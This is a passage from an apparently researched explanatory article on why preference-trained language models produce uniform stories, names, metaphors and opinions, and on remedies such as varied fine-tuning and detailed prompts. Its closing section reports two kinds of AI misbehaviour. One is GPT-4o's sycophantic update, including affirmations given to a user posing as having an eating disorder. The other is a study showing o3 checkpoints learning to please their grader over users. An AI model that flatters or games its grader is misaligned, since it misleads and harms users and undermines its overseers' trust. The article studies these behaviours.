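Stories that people wrote for the same prompts scored 0.297 on difference in meaning, so DivLM closed more than half the gap between the original assistant and people. Ten stories by the original assistant covered about two of the nine genres on average, and ten by DivLM covered three or four. The quality score mostly measures whether a story is coherent, on topic and finished. It rose largely because the original assistant often failed to finish its stories.

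The group reward did much less on its own than after the extra fiction. Reinforcement learning can only reward stories that the model writes, so if an assistant almost never writes a western, there is hardly ever one to reward. The usual training may well have removed the westerns, but applying a better objective afterwards doesn't bring most of them back.

In the re-run of Chung and colleagues' method, only 1.7% of the stories were complete. These mostly incomplete stories still scored highest on difference in meaning, so bad writing can easily pass for variety on this measure. Chung and colleagues might have got better results with their own data and settings.

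People don't want variety when a question has one right answer, such as the date of Einstein's birthday. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that lets users switch variety on. During training, the model answers each request in six numbered roles ("You are role 3"), and each answer gets a higher reward the more its meaning differs from the most similar of the other five. As in DivLM, an answer must first reach a minimum quality, here scored by a reward model. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Without a role number, it behaves as an ordinary assistant, and its average score on tests of general ability rose by 10.3 percentage points.

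### Asking for variety

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change what they ask for. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who attributed mode collapse to judges' typicality bias, proposed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. For example, a user might request five stories about the widower and his lodger, with their probabilities, and then pick one at random. The idea is that a model asked for five stories has to include something other than the story it would usually give if asked for one.

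The list may matter more than the probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for every answer the model could think of. They counted the distinct answers, weighted each by a reward model's rating of its quality, and divided by the highest possible total. With 50 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions, the results were:

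| Request | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all the answers | 10.00% | 11.01% |
| List all the answers, with probabilities | 9.24% | 8.65% |
| Original verbalized-sampling instructions | 9.05% | 7.30% |

Most of the answers were short, such as jokes or titles, so stories might turn out differently. In a larger set of questions, a typical model's 50 answers included about 14 different ones when it gave them one at a time and about 28 when it gave them in lists. But with lists, the average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Listed answers were also shorter, and those further down a list tended to be worse.

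Thennal D K and Hatzel asked for variety more directly. They had several models take turns writing stories for the same prompt, showed each one all the earlier stories, and told it to write something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but the models' stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones. They measured similarity with a small program trained to compare plots, which matches human judgments about 77% of the time.

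They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 made stories noticeably more varied in a copy of OLMo that had only been through SFT, but had little effect after preference training. This would be expected if preference training had left the model with few plots to choose from. However, a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so they didn't test adding randomness. Lanchantin and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature in their test with invented people sharply reduced quality without solving the problem.

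### What replaces a banned name?

Names are easier to count than plots. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and tried several ways of stopping the models from reusing names such as Elara and Elias. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name, and divided it between the model's old favourites and newly popular names. They also checked whether the names appear in official registers of real first names. The averages below leave out one model that rarely named anyone:

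| Method | Chance of a shared name | From old favourites | From new ones | Real names in English stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban the model's 20 favourites | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Use a second model as reviewer | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Propose several sets and track names | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

(The last column includes all 20 models.)

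Banning the favourites led models to use other names repeatedly. Google's Gemma began calling characters Hemlock, and a version of Gemma already trained to avoid overused phrases settled on Fitzwilliam. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because squeezing one part makes another swell. The replacements only partly offset the improvement, and the total chance of a shared name still fell by more than three-quarters. A bigger problem was that the models invented so many names. Llama 3.3 70B, which was left out of the averages, had the worst result. It had mostly avoided naming characters, but when given a list of forbidden names it repeatedly used Zorvath and Zephyrine, and its chance of a shared name rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

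A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help at all.

In the most successful method, the model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names, with a probability for each set. A program rejects any set containing a name that makes up 2% or more of the names the model has used before, then picks the most probable remaining set. This uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly.

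Even without the program's record of past names, choosing among the five sets cut the chance of a shared name by 89%. So verbalized sampling can work well when the choice is small and separate from the rest of the story. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not try asking for five sets without probabilities. Filling the blanks with a single set of names helped much less, and Elara remained the most common name in eight of 19 models, so the improvement seems to come from having alternatives to choose from.

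### Fine-tuning on varied examples

Developers could also give the model more varied examples to imitate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests whether ordinary SFT, with no special reward, can bring a model's variety to the level of the people it imitates. It uses the ratio

R = chance that two of the model's answers match ÷ chance that two people's answers match

A model is too uniform if its ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. The researchers trained four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. A second experiment used people's solutions to programming problems. Two models started too uniform and two too varied, and supervised fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level of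 variety.

Too few examples can make things worse. One model began near the human level on the surveys, but its ratio on one of them more than doubled before recovering.

The paper also proves that the two matching probabilities can differ by at most √KL(target ‖ model), where the target is the distribution of people's answers. If the KL divergence is 0.01, they differ by at most 0.1. This guarantee is useful for a survey answer but not for a story, because the divergence adds up from token to token. At an average of 0.01 per token, a 500-token story would have a total divergence of 5. The limit would then be √5, or about 2.2, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. SFT might still make stories as varied as the examples, but that would need a direct test.

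But more training reduces variety if the examples are narrow. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that a model's stories became less varied as they added more SFT examples. Together, the two studies suggest that SFT brings a model's variety closer to that of its examples.

Springer and colleagues propose labeling texts with details such as topic and setting while training the base model. SFT then teaches the model to write an answer that fits a given set of labels, but doesn't change which labels it tends to choose. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes its own labels and then a story to match. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. The method doesn't require changing what any judge likes, but developers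 have to adopt it while training the base model.

### Do readers notice?

People can see the difference when they read several stories together. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used 30 prompts and had three people rate each set of five stories from 1 to 5. DivLM's sets averaged 3.87 for diversity, compared with 2.82 for a rival method, DQO. The two methods' quality ratings were almost the same, at 4.02 and 4.01. The raters didn't see the original assistant's stories, but on the automatic measures DQO's stories were about as varied as the original's. This suggests that a developer can make stories more varied without readers finding them worse.

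Readers of single stories may not notice the difference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three people, including one of the researchers, compare pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. In 12 comparisons of stories written with and without the name-tracking method, the majority found the tracked names more natural six times and the ordinary names twice, with four ties. The majority judged the ordinary stories more creative in seven of the ten comparisons that weren't ties. Either result could easily be due to chance.

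The only statistically significant preference was for reading stories from the version with a reviewer, which won eight of nine comparisons against the ordinary stories. One result that strong isn't surprising when nine preferences were tested.

Raters can't see much repetition in only a pair of stories. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos showed raters five stories for one prompt, enough to spot repetition, and asked how varied the stories were, but not whether the raters wanted variety. Someone who asks for a single bedtime story may not care whether four others would have been similar, but a writer looking for ideas probably would.

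## What carries over from fiction markets to AI models?

Some methods make a model's stories more varied by lowering the reward for repeating a plot. Crowding also lowers that reward in a fiction market. The table compares the two systems on this and six other points.

| | Fiction market | Preference-trained model | Convergence in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Thousands of writers with their own habits | A few companies, whose models each answer millions of people | More likely |
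| Judges | Readers, through what they buy and finish | Paid judges, other AI models and some users | More likely, because developers pool their choices into one score |
| What a judge sees | One work after another, over years | Usually two answers to one request | More likely |
| Boredom | Readers may tire of a formula and move on | The score stays the same however often the model repeats itself | More likely |
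| Niches | Can pay once the popular genre is crowded | Earn no extra reward when the popular genre is crowded | More likely |
| Starting point | Convention and habit, which any writer may ignore | A KL penalty for moving away from the reference model | Less likely |
| Requests | Readers choose among finished works | Users can describe the story they want | Less likely |

The rows on boredom and niches shouldn't count as separate evidence, because both follow from an ordinary reward model scoring each answer alone.

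Competition between AI companies could bring back some of the reward for serving niches. In the example with 80 mainstream readers and 20 niche ones, nobody wrote for the niche until there were five authors. But few companies can afford to train a leading model, and most customers probably choose a model for its help with their work, so a large company would gain little by specializing in strange fiction. A small developer could specialize more cheaply by fine-tuning an existing model.

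The KL penalty helps preserve variety in a model's output, and writers have no equivalent protection. But developers usually use the model from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the reference, so the penalty can only preserve the variety that remains after SFT.

### Werewolves and lighthouses

Serial apps such as ReelShort and Galatea are known for secret billionaires and werewolf romances, while a model asked for a story on no particular subject tends to write about a lighthouse keeper. Hamilton and Mimno note that the common occupations in the models' stories, such as clockmaker and innkeeper, suggest an idyllic, pre-modern setting. The word "light" appears in 84% of the stories.

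This fact is the hardest to reconcile with the analogy. If optimizing for approval always led to whatever people like most, the apps and the models should have produced similar stories.

People do ask models for livelier stories. For *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) collected 275,635 story requests from the logs of a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. Their classifier marked 43.5% of the requests as explicit (containing sexual or fetish content or bodily humour), compared with 8.5% of the logs as a whole. Heavy users made many of the explicit requests, so the share of people who want such stories may be much lower. Even so, these requests make lighthouse stories a surprising default for a system that learned from demand.

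One explanation is that the apps and the AI developers count dislike differently. Suppose 10 people in 100 would each pay $20 to follow a werewolf serial, and the other 90 can't stand werewolves. All 100 find a lighthouse story pleasant, but nobody would pay for a second episode. An app earns $200 from the werewolf serial and nothing from the lighthouse story. The 90 people who dislike werewolves don't reduce that revenue, because they never open the serial. If the same 100 people compare the two stories for an AI developer, the lighthouse story wins 90 to 10, which gives it a lead of about 2.2 points in the reward model. Unlike payments, pairwise votes don't reflect how badly a few people want something, only how many prefer it. The compromise story beat romances, westerns and ghost stories in the same way.

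Paid judges of AI output also read differently from fiction subscribers. Subscribers choose a serial for fun and may stay up to finish it, while judges read whatever they are assigned, often only a few hundred words, and may have to follow the developer's guidelines on sex and violence. Cliffhangers are also less useful in AI output when there is no next episode to sell.

Content rules could have a similar effect. Hamilton and Mimno observe that OLMo rarely writes adult stories. A rule against them would exclude much of what the apps sell, but it wouldn't explain the lighthouse.

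An experiment could separate these causes. Developers could train one copy of a base model on which stories people keep reading and another on which of two stories people prefer, with the same content rules for both. They could then repeat the training with looser rules. If the first copy wrote about werewolves and the second about lighthouses under the same rules, the difference would come from the training signal. If loosening the rules led both copies to write about werewolves, the rules would be responsible. Without such an experiment, fiction markets give some reason to expect a model to write a narrower range of stories, but we can't use them to predict which stories it will settle on.

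### What detailed requests change

A user who wants a werewolf story can ask a chatbot for one, so the chatbot's default matters most when a request leaves the story open. The median request in Deshmukh and colleagues' collection is 114 words long, but they excluded requests under 20 words, so their figures don't show how many people just type "Write a story".

Users also add variety by revising their requests. Deshmukh and colleagues found 24,291 groups of requests in which someone had reworked the same basic idea. The most common revisions added to, changed or extended the plot, while others swapped the characters or moved the story to another fictional universe. In 94% of cases, the revised request came in a new conversation, so looking only within conversations would have missed most of them.

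Giving models a one-line premise isn't enough to make their stories as varied as people's. The stories that Thennal D K and Hatzel found so alike all came from specific premises.

Longer requests can do much more. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write the first chapters of novels. The basic request was one line naming the genre. The detailed request told GPT-5 to plan the chapter, aim for originality and write as an imaginary author, whose biography of about 100 words resembled a real novelist's. Wilkens then measured the average similarity between texts, with an emphasis on content, form and style. Lower numbers mean more variety:

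| Genre | Human novels | GPT-5, basic request | GPT-5, detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-style literary fiction | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.580 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.601 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.610 |

With detailed requests, GPT-5's chapters were more varied than human novels in all three genres. This comparison may overstate the model's variety, because the score for a long novel averages several parts of the book, which smooths out its peculiarities, while each AI text is a single chapter. Detailed requests also clearly increased variety compared with basic requests, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

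Much of the benefit seems to come from using different biographies. Wilkens found a similarity of 0.71 among prize-style chapters that GPT-5 wrote from the same biography, higher than with the basic request. Telling GPT-5 to write as if it were a particular year between 2005 and 2016 made no measurable difference. So many users sending different requests could get varied chapters, while one user who sent the same detailed request ten times would get ten very similar chapters.

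Wilkens did not test the parts of the detailed request separately, so the instruction to be original may also have helped. The measure could miss repetition that a reader would notice, such as the same name in every chapter. The chapters became more varied but not much more like human fiction. The prize-style chapters' average similarity to human prize novels rose only from 0.525 to 0.541.

The wording of a request can affect the originality of a model's ideas about as much as the choice of model does. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the question 100 times each. The version of the question accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, and the model for 41%. A model can give the same highly original idea every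 time, though, so these figures don't measure variety.

### Metaphors, opinions and random numbers

Models also repeat themselves outside fiction. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 questions without a single right answer from real chatbot logs. The original questions were 15 to 200 characters long, so most were much shorter than the typical story request in Deshmukh and colleagues' collection.

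Jiang and colleagues put 100 of the questions to each of 25 models, 50 times per question. A program scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

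Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to different questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues describe as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by pairing answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of just over 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

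Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might do it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the participants' answers.

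They also tested whether rewording a question helps. The two rewordings that worked best were telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and telling it to work out what most models would say and do something else. Across twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could sort by idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports a similar result for teaching comments. Asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for diversity reduced the similarity of their comments by 28%, but the comments were still 27% more uniform than those written by people. The models used a wider vocabulary to make much the same kinds of comment, and they still rarely asked open-ended questions.

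Jiang and colleagues also found a possible link to preference training. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, then compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed. Some decline is unavoidable among near-equal answers, because there is little difference to detect. But preference training magnifies small differences in score, so even small errors could make one of two equally good answers far more common.

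Models can fail to vary their answers even when variation is all the user wants. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of its replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 more than half the time. Similarly, models barred from using the name Elara settle on another name.

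This causes problems for researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas with six traits, including age, education and political party, and asked each persona the same opinion question 50 times. In 57% of cases, it gave the same answer every time. One real person might be just as consistent, but many people who share those six traits disagree with each other. GPT-4o could still describe a range of opinion that its individual answers didn't show. When Jang and colleagues instead asked it to estimate how the public's answers would divide, the error against real survey results was less than half as large.

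Researchers tested OLMo-2 at successive stages of training, using five tasks in which the model had to choose among options with stated probabilities. The share of replies that would have to change to match those probabilities was 24% for the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after direct preference optimization and 44% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A Mistral model whose training reportedly included supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback also did much worse than its base model. Preference optimization therefore seems to add to this kind of narrowing, but other training can produce it too.

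The range of subjects in an answer can also narrow. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) finds that, in writing about climate change, base models cover the most varied topics and post-training reduces this variety. In the previous generation, large models lost more variety than small ones. The leading models have regained some of it, but are no more varied than the small ones.

### Flattery and pleasing the grader

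Optimizing for approval can also change a model's character. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable, a behavior usually called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT develop over time.

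In a longer follow-up, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users rated it well in A/B tests. The article also repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

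The update resembles an app that keeps strengthening its cliffhangers because each change improves its metrics. But flattery is a different kind of convergence from a shared plot. If a model tells two people with opposite opinions that they are brilliant, its answers differ in content and share only an attitude. A study that compares many answers to one question could miss this. To detect it, researchers would have to ask the same question several times while pretending to hold a different opinion each time.

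OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight and let people choose among several default personalities. It pointed out that one default can't suit everyone when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A choice of personalities could increase variety across the audience. It would do less to reduce flattery, because a model could learn to tell people they are right whether its personality is blunt or cheerful.

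A sycophantic model pleases the person who asked. A model might also learn to please whoever or whatever grades its answers in training, even if it has learned that users want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, describes a way to distinguish pleasing the user from pleasing the grader.

Suppose a model starts writing happy endings after researchers teach it that its grader likes them. It may be writing for the grader, or it may have inferred that readers like happy endings too. To tell which, the study teaches the model that the grader's and readers' preferences conflict, for example that the grader likes happy endings and readers prefer sad ones. It does this by training the model on invented documents that state these preferences as facts.

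The researchers applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. Later copies sided with the grader more often, much like the Kindle authors who stuffed their books to raise Amazon's page count. If one grader with fixed tastes marks most of a model's work, a model that writes for the grader will drift toward those tastes, whatever its users want. However, the run included no safety training, and the researchers had implanted the conflicting beliefs, so we can't infer from this result how often finished assistants behave this way.

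### Written principles and checkable tasks

Pooled approval is only one influence on current models. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it starts from principles in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and uses signals such as users' ratings to teach models to apply them. A principle can conflict with what people reward. A novelist may give a thumbs-down to an honest review of a bad novel, but a developer can still train the model to write honest reviews.

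With *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. A model that follows this well should write the werewolf story in as much detail as the user describes it, if the story is within those limits. But the five values give little help in choosing a plot when a user types only "Write a story".

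Written principles can also make models more alike. One document applies to every conversation, so if it leads the model to reassure people in a particular way, the model will reassure millions of people that way. The romance trade's rule about happy endings has a similar effect. OpenAI has dropped much of the Model Spec's detailed advice on style, which could let the model's style vary more or give the judges' tastes more influence over choices the document used to cover.

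Developers also train current models on tasks that a program can check. Flattery doesn't help a model pass a test that runs its code. The error in OLMo-2's choices rose slightly during RLVR, so checkable tasks don't always preserve variety. But the version of OLMo 3 trained only with RLVR kept nearly all of its base model's variety. A model trained more on such tasks and less on judges' preferences might therefore lose less variety, although the GPT-4o update suggests that the balance between signals can matter as much as which signals a developer uses.
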